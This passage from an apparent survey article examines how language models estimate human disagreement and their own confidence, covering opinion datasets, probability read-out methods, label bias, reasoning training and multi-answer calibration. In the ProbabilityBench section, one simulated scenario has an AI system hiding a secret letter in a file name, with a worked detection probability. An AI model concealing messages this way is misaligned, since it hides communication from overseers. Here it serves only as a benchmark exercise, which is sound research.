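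If 80% of people in one country and 40% in another answer yes to a question, counting the countries equally gives a reference of 60%. If the first country has ten times as many people and each person counts equally, the reference is 76%. A model that predicts 60% matches the first reference exactly but is 20 percentage points off for each country. GlobalOpinionQA avoids this problem by keeping each country's answers separate, so a question can specify whose opinion the model should estimate. OpinionQA allows similar comparisons between demographic groups in the United States.

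Pew recruits its panel to represent American adults and weights the answers to correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented. The Moral Machine has far more votes, but they come from people who found the website and chose to take part. Having so many votes makes the estimates precise for these volunteers, but it doesn't make the volunteers representative of their countries. Awad and colleagues still found differences between regions, such as a weaker preference for sparing the young in a group of mostly Asian countries. Pooling all the votes would hide such differences.

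### Items with exactly known probabilities

All these datasets estimate probabilities from a limited number of people. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, instead simulate events whose probabilities they can calculate exactly. Their three artificial worlds concern whether a scientific paper will be accepted, whether a company will default on its debts, and whether an AI system has hidden a secret letter in a file name. In each world, a program draws a set of hidden facts $z$, applies a fixed rule to decide the outcome and writes a memo that reveals only some of the facts. The correct probability follows from counting the possibilities that fit the memo:

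$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{memo}) = \frac{\sum_{z \text{ gives this memo and yes}} P(z)}{\sum_{z \text{ gives this memo}} P(z)}$$

The file-name world has the simplest calculation. Half the time, the AI system replaces one letter of a random 16-letter identifier with the secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. In one memo, the report is an error report, the secret letter lies between a and h, and the identifier is bygo-uzdl-bvqu-hrjt. For error reports, the relevant position is the thirteenth, which contains an h. If the system hid the letter, the chance of finding an h there is 1/8, since the secret could be any of eight letters. If it did not, the chance is 1/26. The two cases were equally likely beforehand, so

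$$P(\text{hidden}) = \frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.765$$

If the thirteenth letter had been outside the range a to h, the probability would have been zero. The models are not given the rule and have to infer it from other memos with known outcomes.

Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 such examples each and tested them on 900 new memos per world. Eight of the models were ordinary generative models, and the other eight were "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing text. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest KL divergence from the exact probabilities on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two worlds. Decision models offered most of the best combinations of price and accuracy.

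Extra examples did not always help. On paper acceptance, going from no examples to 50 improved the decision model Jev from 0.248 to 0.203 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. Predicting the overall acceptance rate of 24% for every paper would score about 0.36, based on the entropies Dai and colleagues report. With 50 examples, Luna therefore did worse on average than this constant prediction, which ignores the memos, although its results varied considerably between runs.

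Exact probabilities also let researchers check the methods they use with human votes. Dai and colleagues drew several simulated labels per memo and fitted a predictor to the observed shares. With only a few labels per memo, the predictor could match the distribution of those shares well and still be far from the distribution of true probabilities. For example, if every item has a true probability of one half, two votes per item will agree half the time, and the items will seem to differ in probability when they do not.

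In another experiment, Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent access to the test outcomes, and in one case its program scored 100% on predicting defaults. Its expected accuracy, calculated from the exact probabilities, was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best possible forecaster would achieve. This check isn't possible with human votes, because the exact probabilities behind them are unknown. ChaosNLI has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its votes in training, and a model that had memorised them would appear perfectly calibrated to human judgments.

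ProbabilityBench cannot replace human votes, however, because its uncertainty comes from missing facts about an event. Each memo has one intended reading and each question has two outcomes, one of which is correct, so no annotator has to interpret a vague word or decide what counts as an insult. The memos also come from fixed templates and already contain assessments such as "the technical argument is sound", so a model never has to judge an actual paper or a company's accounts.

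The probabilities are exact only within the simulation, because Dai and colleagues chose the rules and their weights. A model with accurate knowledge of real peer review could lose points for applying it. A model may also score poorly because it failed to infer the rule from 25 examples, rather than because it handles uncertainty badly. And a model that infers every rule perfectly may still be unable to predict how Americans would answer Pew's question about guns, because that depends on knowing what people believe.

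## How is a model's uncertainty read out, and does the method change the result?

Comparing a model with people's votes requires probabilities from the model. Researchers obtain these in four ways, which can give very different numbers for the same item.

In one Gab Hate Corpus post, the writer is done talking peacefully to liberals, calls them animals and wants them removed from the country. Three quarters of the annotators labelled the post hate speech. The four results in the table are invented, but one model could produce all of them without contradicting itself.

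| Method | Request | Possible result | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | "Is this hate speech? A: yes, B: no" | A 0.97, B 0.03 | How likely the model is to give each answer, usually taken as its own confidence | Token probabilities |
| Repeated answers | The same question, ten times | Ten times "yes" | The same, estimated from a sample | Text only |
| Stated confidence | "Answer, and say how likely you are to match the majority" | "Yes, 90%" | Own confidence | Text only |
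| Verbalised distribution | "What share of annotators would call this hate speech?" | "70%" | Expected human division | Text only |

To get a probability for each option from a model's token probabilities, one adds up the probabilities of the tokens that stand for that option, then rescales the sums so that they total 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60, "Yes" 0.20, "no" 0.05 and unrelated tokens 0.15, the option "yes" gets 0.80/0.85, or 0.94. Anyone can do this with a model they run themselves, but companies restrict access to their models' probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, and according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, commercial services rarely disclose option probabilities at all.

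Repeating the question works with any model but gives a coarse estimate. If a model has a 75% chance of saying "yes", the share of "yes" in ten answers will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and the share in a hundred by about 4. The sampling temperature also changes the result because it divides the logits, as in temperature scaling. At a common setting of 0.7, a model whose token probability for "yes" is 0.75 will say "yes" 83% of the time. Models that reason in writing before they answer need to be asked repeatedly even when their token probabilities are available. They have usually reached a conclusion before they give the answer, so their uncertainty appears mainly as different conclusions in different runs.

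The wording of the question determines what token probabilities and repeated answers measure. If the model is asked whether a post is hate speech, both show how firmly it favours its own answer. If 75% of annotators said "yes" and the model is asked to reply as a randomly chosen annotator, it should say "yes" 75% of the time. If it is asked for the label most annotators chose, it should say "yes" every time, because that is the correct answer. Several of the studies below change both the method and the question, which makes their results harder to interpret.

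### Token probabilities when the odds are known

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, tested token probabilities on requests with known odds, such as flipping a coin or picking a card. They gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten such requests, five times each, and then repeated them with a cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The table lists the average probability each model assigned to the answer it gave.

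| Request | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with cue | DeepSeek | DeepSeek with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.4 |

Both models answered "heads" every time. The cue usually brought GPT-4.1 somewhat closer to the correct odds, but it made DeepSeek almost certain to answer the seven of hearts. Yet both models could state the correct odds in conversation. A token probability of 1.0 for "heads" therefore means that the model will almost certainly write "heads", not that it has the wrong odds for a coin.

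The experiment is small, and some of DeepSeek's numbers are puzzling. DeepSeek rolled a four in all ten runs, which would be very unlikely if the probability of a four had really been between 0.3 and 0.6. But the coin result is clear for both models, and a coin flip involves no missing knowledge, ambiguous wording or difference of opinion. If token probabilities fail to reproduce a 50–50 split even here, lopsided token probabilities on a contested question are weak evidence that the model predicts people will agree.

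### Option order and wording

Multiple-choice questions add their own bias, because many models favour particular labels or positions. *GYROval* cites earlier work in which 43 models favoured the option labelled "A" even after researchers shuffled the options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale of survey questions for a small model with about 3.5 billion parameters, and the model's average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

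Position bias differs between models. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test on the morals of fables, Llama 3.3 seemed to favour the second option and DeepSeek V3 chose the last one less often than expected, while GPT-4o showed little or no bias. Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a study with almost 38,000 variations of survey-style questions, in which models leaned towards "no" in English.

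The usual remedy for label bias is to present the options in different orders and average the results. This keeps the bias from favoring any one answer, but it can make a model look undecided. Suppose a model's odds for calling the Gab post hate speech would be 3 to 1 without label bias, but its bias toward "A" multiplies the odds of whichever answer has that label by 20. Its probability of "yes" is then 0.98 when "yes" is option A and 0.13 when it is option B. The average is 0.56, which looks like a forecast of an almost even split, although the probability would be 0.75 without the bias. Researchers can detect this by reporting the results for each order separately.

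Researchers can also estimate a model's label bias and subtract it. *RBCorr* (2026) proposes a correction that needs token probabilities, and notes that estimating the bias from repeated answers instead may be less precise. Reading the model's written answer rather than the first token's probability also helps. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which the option with the most probable first token often differed from the answer the model then wrote, especially in models that followed instructions poorly. The written answers also changed less when researchers reordered the options.

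A verbalised distribution doesn't require the model to choose a letter, but the rest of the prompt can still influence it. In the study by Ni and colleagues, which used verbalised estimates for most of its analysis, adding five examples with known vote shares to the prompt made the estimates less accurate in all 15 comparisons on HelpSteer2, but similar examples made them more accurate in 12 of 15 on the Gab Hate Corpus.

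### When two methods give different top answers

The method can change which answer a model predicts will be most popular, as well as how confident the model looks. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict how people in 66 countries and regions had answered the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The top answer by token probability differed from the top answer in the verbalised distribution on 37% of questions.

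Neither token probabilities nor verbalised distributions consistently gave a top answer closer to the one people chose most often. The verbalised distributions were better overall because the token probabilities concentrated too heavily on one or two options. Across six models and three other sets of opinion questions, Liu and colleagues measured how spread out the distributions were, on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (an even spread). People's answers averaged 0.75, the token probabilities 0.32 and the verbalised distributions 0.85, which is slightly too flat.

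That flatness can produce misleading results. When OLMo-3.1-32B described opinions without a specified country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its answers among 66 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so any flat forecast fits them well. A good score for one population may therefore reflect how divided that population is rather than what the model has learned about it.

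The prompt may explain why the token probabilities were sharp. For countries, it called for a single answer from "a typical respondent", while the verbalised version called for the distribution of answers. A model that always gives the most common answer is arguably following the first prompt correctly.

Liu and colleagues want a distribution that also reflects what the model would answer, so they mix the two:

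$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{verbalised}}$$

They choose the weight $w$ so that the top answer of the mixture usually matches the top token. On average, agreement with the top token rose from 71.6% for the verbalised distribution alone to 95.6% for the mixture. The average TVD from people's answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338, even though the mixture had almost the same average spread as those answers (0.73 against 0.75). The mixture may help to describe a model's behaviour, but the verbalised distribution alone would be better for estimating public opinion.

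### Verbalised estimates against repeated answers

In 2023, researchers mostly compared token probabilities with repeated answers. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) tested both on ChaosNLI, using models that are now obsolete, and found that the better method depended on the model and the answer format. For the larger OPT-IML model, repeated answers were closer to the human votes than token probabilities were when the model wrote out the label, but slightly further away when it chose a number. Lee and colleagues asked the models to solve the task without mentioning that people might disagree.

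Ni and colleagues did mention it, and they added verbalised estimates. They used five datasets: the Gab Hate Corpus, HelpSteer2, and three yes-or-no tasks made from the GoEmotions labels, on whether a comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. From each dataset they took 1,000 random items and another 200 with high disagreement, meaning that at least two annotators dissented and the minority held between a third and half of the votes.

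The study's design combined five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with three kinds of reasoning, two ways of obtaining the probabilities, and prompts with or without examples. This gave 60 setups, but six were dropped because sampling the largest model repeatedly was too expensive. The study measured variance correlation (how well a model's uncertainty matches people's) and the average absolute error in the estimated share.

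Verbalised estimates did better than repeated answers in 95.0% of 120 paired comparisons on variance correlation. On the error in the share, they did better in 92.5% of comparisons on random items and 98.3% on items with high disagreement. But repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority label, and verbalised estimates did better in only 28.3% of those comparisons. The table shows the size of these differences for Llama-3.3-70B on the Gab posts, without examples or written reasoning. F1 measures accuracy on the majority label by combining the proportion of hateful posts that the model finds with the proportion of its "hateful" labels that are correct.

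| Measure | Verbalised estimate | Ten repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance correlation, random posts | 0.337 | 0.074 |
| Error in share, random posts | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| F1 on majority label, random posts | 0.274 | 0.298 |
| Error in share, high-disagreement posts | 0.262 | 0.478 |

However, the two methods also used different questions. The verbalised estimate came from asking what share of annotators would call the post hate speech, while the repeated answers came from asking how the majority would label it. If 60% of annotators say "yes", a model that predicts the majority label perfectly answers "yes" ten times out of ten, so its estimated share is 100%, which is 40 percentage points too high. Such a model would have an error between 0.33 and 0.50 on every high-disagreement item, and most of the errors from repeated answers were in that range.

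The results are therefore strong evidence for asking models about disagreement directly, but they don't show how accurate repeated answers would be if each prompt asked for the reply of one random annotator. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that, on opinion surveys, models described distributions more accurately than they sampled from them, so verbalised estimates might well be more accurate in that fairer test too.

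### Reasoning and RLVR

Ni and colleagues also compared RLHF models with models trained by RLVR to reason at length, matching them by size and base model. They tested the RLHF models with and without chain-of-thought prompting (an instruction to write out reasoning before answering). All the results below use verbalised estimates.

Chain-of-thought helped the RLHF models, reducing the error in the share in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on high-disagreement items. The RLVR models won only 18% of comparisons on high-disagreement items, and forcing them to continue reasoning when they were about to stop rarely made a significant difference. Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning is probably not the problem, and suggest that training on tasks with a single correct answer makes models worse at representing several defensible answers.

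To look for an explanation, they read the models' reasoning on items where DeepSeek-R1, the largest RLVR model, and its RLHF counterpart DeepSeek-V3 gave very different estimates. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's covered how people with different backgrounds might react. On posts that attacked "the left", R1's reasoning did not treat the left as a protected group, but V3's included the point that people on the left might be offended. Covering more reactions did not always improve the estimate. An RLHF model predicted that 60% of annotators would call the post "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech and an R1 model predicted 30%, but none did.

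The model-by-model results show that an RLVR model counted as winning only if it beat both versions of its RLHF counterpart, with and without chain-of-thought. If all three were equally good, it would win about a third of the time, so the 18% should be compared with that baseline. The RLVR models won less than a third of comparisons on high-disagreement items, but on random items they won 40% on variance correlation and 62% on the error in the share.

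Selecting items with high disagreement also favours models that tend to answer close to 50%. The minority held at least a third of the votes on these items, so a constant forecast of 50% would never be more than 0.17 off. The language models did worse than this constant, with average errors from 0.19 to 0.29. ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 votes, had an error of only 0.094 on that dataset's high-disagreement items. Yet its variance correlation on the random items was 0.003, so it could hardly tell which responses divide people. In 87.5% of the cases where R1 and V3 disagreed, V3's estimate was closer to an even split. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that this helps on items chosen for disagreement but hurts on items where people agree.

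Four of the five RLVR models are distilled versions of R1 that learned by imitating its written reasoning and did not go through RLVR themselves. These four won only 4 of their 40 comparisons on high-disagreement items, while R1 won 5 of 10 against V3, some by tiny margins. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the distilled models on such items, but much weaker evidence that RLVR causes the problem.

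### Calibration and predicting disagreement

A 2025 study by Yoon and colleagues found that this kind of reasoning makes models better calibrated about their own answers. Ni and colleagues see no contradiction, because they regard calibration and predicting disagreement as separate abilities. In their example, a model that is 100% sure of the majority label, and right, has zero calibration error even though 40% of people chose the other label.

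The example proves that a model can have one ability without the other. It doesn't show whether models good at one tend to be good at the other, because the two studies used different tasks. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same models, on the same items, for both their confidence and their estimate of how people split. Until they do, a good calibration score for a model's stated confidence is weak evidence of how well it can estimate that split.

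### Emotion labels

Newer work still often measures uncertainty from repeated answers. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare four models with the annotators of 2,000 GoEmotions comments. The models chose from the same labels as the annotators and could pick more than one. Each model labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. The study also used EmoBank, a dataset in which people rated sentences on numerical scales, and collected 640,000 responses across the two datasets.

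The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answers and people's votes on GoEmotions, and the rank correlation between their entropies. For comparison, Inoshita and colleagues included a small RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions.

| Model | Divergence from votes (lower is better) | Entropy correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.471 |
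| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

The general-purpose models were only slightly less certain on comments that divided people more. With three to five votes per comment, even a perfect model would fall well short of a correlation of 1, but RoBERTa's result shows that the other four models could have done better. RoBERTa's lead may be somewhat exaggerated, since the 2,000 comments came from the same corpus as its training data and some could have been in that data.

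Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the four partly because it chose "neutral" more often than people did. Its EmoBank ratings similarly stayed close to the middle of the scale. That gave it the smallest average error, although GPT-5.4-mini's ratings followed the differences between sentences more closely.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model closer to the votes, but Qwen3-8B's divergence fell from 0.547 to 0.454 and GPT-5.4-mini's only from 0.575 to 0.554. GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation hardly changed (0.216 at temperature 0 and 0.209 at temperature 1), so sampling it at the higher temperature gave almost no extra information about which comments divide people. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so most of the entropy must come from answers that list several emotions.

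The models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright. Across comments, the correlation between each model's rates and people's rates was between 0.63 and 0.76 for gratitude, but between 0.06 and 0.18 for realisation, the emotion of suddenly understanding something. Inoshita and colleagues also tried correcting the models' rates separately for each emotion. This reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but increased it for Qwen3-8B, and none of the corrected models came close to RoBERTa.

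Inoshita and colleagues caution that sampling a model repeatedly does not simulate a group of people, whose disagreement comes from differences in perception, culture and context. In their prompt, they also asked only which emotions a comment expresses, without mentioning other readers. A model could therefore be able to predict how annotators would disagree and still do badly on this test.

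## How is confidence scored when several answers or readings are right?

When a question comes with a fixed list of options, researchers can compare a model's probabilities for them directly with people's votes. Most questions to a chatbot have no such list, so the model writes its own answer. Suppose a question has four correct answers and a model gives each of them a quarter of the time. The usual way to estimate confidence from repeated answers is to take the share of the most common one, which here is 0.25. But the model is always right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of such questions would be 0.75.

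Consistency is a reasonable measure of confidence when only one answer is right, because a model that can answer correctly will repeat that answer. If a question has four right answers, a model that can produce all of them can give a different one each time, so it appears underconfident. The opposite error, overconfidence, occurs on comments that people disagree about, where models often give the same label every time.

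### Falling confidence on easier questions

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured this effect with MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions about awards, political offices, regions of countries, rivers, languages and types of number. Each of these six domains has 500 questions with one correct answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years, and a longer period makes more answers correct. The questions therefore draw on the same kind of knowledge whatever the number of answers.

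They tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on nine models from four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT). The table shows average accuracy and some of the confidence estimates for Llama-3.1-70B, in per cent. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the answers after grouping those with the same meaning, and is converted to a confidence score here.

| | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
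| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Consistency of repeated answers | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer against other candidates | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 87.8 |

As the number of correct answers rises, accuracy rises but consistency-based confidence falls. By this measure, the model is slightly overconfident on single-answer questions and 26 percentage points underconfident on questions with six answers. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so it is at least 0.26 on the six-answer questions. The model's stated confidence hardly changes with the number of answers and is far too high throughout.

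The drop varied widely by model. From one correct answer to six, confidence measured by consistency fell by 15.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B, but by only 5.6 for the 8B version and 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. To explain this, Wang and colleagues counted the distinct answers that each model gave with a total probability above 0.1. Larger models had more such answers, and the gap between larger and smaller models grew with the number of correct answers. A large model that can name all six winners of a prize will look less confident than a small model that can name only one and gives that name every time.

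### Adding up the candidates

Wang and colleagues propose Semantic Confidence Aggregation, which adds up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of using only the most common answer's probability.

A hypothetical example shows why this can work. Suppose researchers sample ten answers from a model and add up the probabilities of the distinct answers. A model that splits its probability evenly over four answers will usually produce all four, and the sum will average about 0.94. A model that spreads its probability evenly over forty guesses will produce about nine of them, and the sum will average about 0.22. Scoring by consistency would also separate these two models, but it would rate the first well below a model that gives the same answer every time.

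However, the sum doesn't indicate which answers are right. A model that splits its probability evenly between two candidates on a single-answer question gets a sum close to 1, although it will be wrong half the time. The method relies on models spreading their probability over many answers when they lack the relevant knowledge, so it fails when a model concentrates its probability on a few wrong ones.

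Wang and colleagues evaluated the methods with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-70B, consistency scored 80.2% on single-answer questions and 75.3% on the full mixture. That drop of about five points is moderate, although Wang and colleagues write that existing methods "collapse" on mixed questions. Their remedy, adding up the candidates, scored 80.5% and 76.7%, only 1.4 points better than consistency on the mixture. Only one method fell below chance, dropping from 60.7% to 48.4%. It had the model list several candidates with a confidence for each, and perhaps it did badly because the model divided its confidence among answers that were all correct.

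### Listing every answer

Earlier results on multi-answer questions look more favourable to consistency. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) introduced a dataset of 2,042 questions that ask for all the correct answers, such as the names of the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. The questions cover world knowledge (642), mathematics (400) and common sense (1,000). Averaged over five models, consistency had an AUROC of 78.7% on comparable single-answer questions and 78.1% on MAQA.

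The difference from MACE comes from the task. A model that knows all three judges writes the same list each time it is asked for all of them, so consistency still indicates knowledge, but its answers vary when it is asked to name only one.

Token probabilities did worse on MAQA, because a model that is about to list three names must still start with one of them. Yang and colleagues compared this result with results on AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset of real search questions. More than half of the questions have several readings, and AmbigQA includes a rewritten question and an answer for each reading. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3-8B.

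| Estimate | World knowledge, one answer | World knowledge, several (MAQA) | AmbigQA, one answer | AmbigQA, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Consistency | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Questions with several readings worsened calibration scores much less than questions with several correct answers. Yang and colleagues explain that models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it as if it were the only one. The scores stay relatively stable because the models ignore the ambiguity, which users are unlikely to want.

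GPT-4's consistency was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when question types were mixed. On world knowledge, its AUROC was 0.79 for single-answer questions and 0.77 for multi-answer questions, but 0.71 for the two together. Typical consistency probably differs between the two kinds of question, so the same score can indicate a likely right answer for one and a likely wrong answer for the other.

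### Grouping answers and accepting any valid one

Scoring free-text answers begins with grouping those that mean the same thing. Suppose a question asks for one winner of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared. In ten replies, a model writes "Martin Perl" three times, "Martin Lewis Perl" twice, "Frederick Reines" four times and "Wolfgang Pauli" once. Counting exact strings makes Reines the top answer, with 0.4 of the replies. A second model can check whether each pair of answers means the same thing. This merges the two forms of Perl's name and gives Perl 0.5, Reines 0.4 and Pauli 0.1.

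How strictly answers are matched to the references can matter as much as the confidence method. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) scored Qwen3-14B's answers on AmbigQA against the reference answers. A language model acting as judge marked 53% as correct, but a stricter scoring program, which did not accept "2001" for "2001 fiscal year", gave an average score of 0.33. A model with an average confidence of 45% would be underconfident by the judge's standard and overconfident by the program's.

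The next step is to accept any valid answer. If $A$ is the set of valid answers and $\hat{y}$ the model's reply, the model is calibrated when

$$P(\hat{y} \in A \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

One can then compute ECE or the Brier score as usual. In the Nobel example, nine of the ten replies are valid, so a random reply has a 0.9 chance of being right. The top answer's share, 0.5, is therefore the wrong measure of confidence when any valid answer counts. Researchers can calculate the 0.9 only because they have the list of winners. The model has to estimate it another way, for instance by judging whether its own reply is acceptable.

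The list also has to be complete, or some correct replies will count as errors. The rule is too lenient when the valid answers contradict each other. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" Since both "yes" and "no" counted as correct, all five models were 100% accurate on these questions.

### Fixing a reading

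If a benchmark accepts any valid answer to an ambiguous question, a model gets credit even when it answers a question the user didn't ask. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A benchmark can avoid the problem by asking about each film separately and comparing the model's confidence in each answer with whether that answer is right. Each rewritten question has one right answer, so this is ordinary calibration.

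A model that must reply without asking needs a second estimate as well. If $w_r$ is the probability that the user means reading $r$, the chance that answer $y$ is what the user wants is

$$P(y \text{ is right}) = \sum_r w_r \, P(y \text{ is right} \mid r)$$

Suppose 70% of users who ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* mean the 2016 film, and the model is 95% sure that Scarlett Johansson voiced it there. If the model is certain she didn't voice it in the 1967 film, its confidence in the answer "Scarlett Johansson" should be 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%. AmbigQA's rewritten questions are enough to test the model's confidence within each reading. Testing its estimate of which film users mean would require data on how often they mean each one.

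### Scoring against an answer distribution

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) give each valid answer a reference probability instead of treating all valid answers alike. They took questions from MAQA and AmbigQA in a form that calls for a single answer, such as "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" This question has several answers but isn't ambiguous, though the paper uses "ambiguity" for both cases. They searched English Wikipedia for passages that mention both the question's keywords and a valid answer, and used another model to check that each passage states the fact. Elsa had 188 such passages and Anna had 91, so the reference distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. The resulting dataset has 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

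The reasoning is that an ideally trained model would reproduce the frequencies in its training data, for which Wikipedia is a substitute. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions for most questions. This agreement shows that the counts are stable, but not that a good answer should follow them. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution, even with unlimited data.

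Three invented models on the *Frozen* question show what this kind of scoring rewards. Olaf, the third model's occasional answer, is a snowman.

| Model's answers | Chance of a valid reply | Share of top answer | TVD from reference | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsa 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.33 | infinite |
| Elsa 40%, Anna 40%, Olaf 20% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

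Both distances rank a model that is wrong one time in five above one that is never wrong. That is a poor ranking for a factual question, because the person asking wants a princess, not Wikipedia's proportions. Scoring against a distribution makes more sense when the proportions themselves matter, such as when a model estimates how people divide on a contested question.

### Why one right answer makes uncertainty easy to read

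Tomov and colleagues define a model's true error on a question as the KL divergence of its answer distribution $p$ from the reference $p^*$. The expected log score is this error plus the entropy of $p^*$, which comes from the question rather than the model.

If only one answer is right, the true answer distribution has zero entropy, and the model's error is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to that answer. If a model divides its probability evenly among four answers, the right one gets at most 25%, so the error is at least 2 bits. A spread-out prediction therefore always means a large error. A prediction concentrated on one answer has either a tiny error or a very large one, and the error is mostly tiny if the model is usually right when it is confident. Tomov and colleagues prove both statements, the second as a probability that depends on the model's average loss and on how often it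 is confident. This explains why the entropy of a model's prediction is a good indicator of its error on ordinary quiz questions.

When several answers can be right, a model's answer probabilities alone no longer show how large its error is. An even split over four answers has an error of zero if all four are right and equally common, but 2 bits if only one is right. More generally, a prediction over $K$ answers has an error of zero if the reference equals the prediction, and at least $\log_2 K$ if the reference puts everything on the answer to which the model gives the lowest probability, which is at most $1/K$. The prediction is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the model's answer probabilities can distinguish them.

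Comparing several models doesn't help either. If three models each assign 100% probability to a different answer, they disagree as much as possible, but their average prediction is exactly right when the three answers are equally common.

The proof does not cover methods that use other information, such as the wording of the question or the model's internal states. Tomov and colleagues therefore also tested small networks trained to predict the error from those states, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without post-training. The score below is the probability that the estimator assigns more uncertainty to whichever of two questions has the larger true error, so random guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the six models. Tomov and colleagues treat each question in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, as having one right answer.

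| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA version | AmbigQA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Repeated prompting with earlier answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Small network on internal states | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results as close to random. That description is fair for the MAQA version but a little harsh for the AmbigQA version, where some estimators reached 0.67 on individual models. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimators did worse than chance, and their more confident predictions had larger errors.

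Part of this reversal follows from defining error as distance from a reference distribution. If a question has ten equally common correct answers and a model always gives the same one, the model is confident and correct but very far from that distribution. An estimator that assigns this model low uncertainty therefore scores badly, although the user gets a right answer every time.

### The same estimator in four tests

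Studies that count any valid answer as correct find smaller losses. Four of them, including the one by Tomov and colleagues, use semantic entropy. Two report a rejection score, which measures how much accuracy improves when the model withholds its most uncertain answers. The score is 0 if this works no better than withholding answers at random and 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer before any correct one.

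| Study | What semantic entropy had to predict | Chance level | One right answer | Several answers or readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomov and colleagues | Distance from Wikipedia shares | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.55 and 0.61 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the reply is valid | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.73, mixed with single-answer questions |
| Goloburda and colleagues | Whether the reply is valid | 0 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
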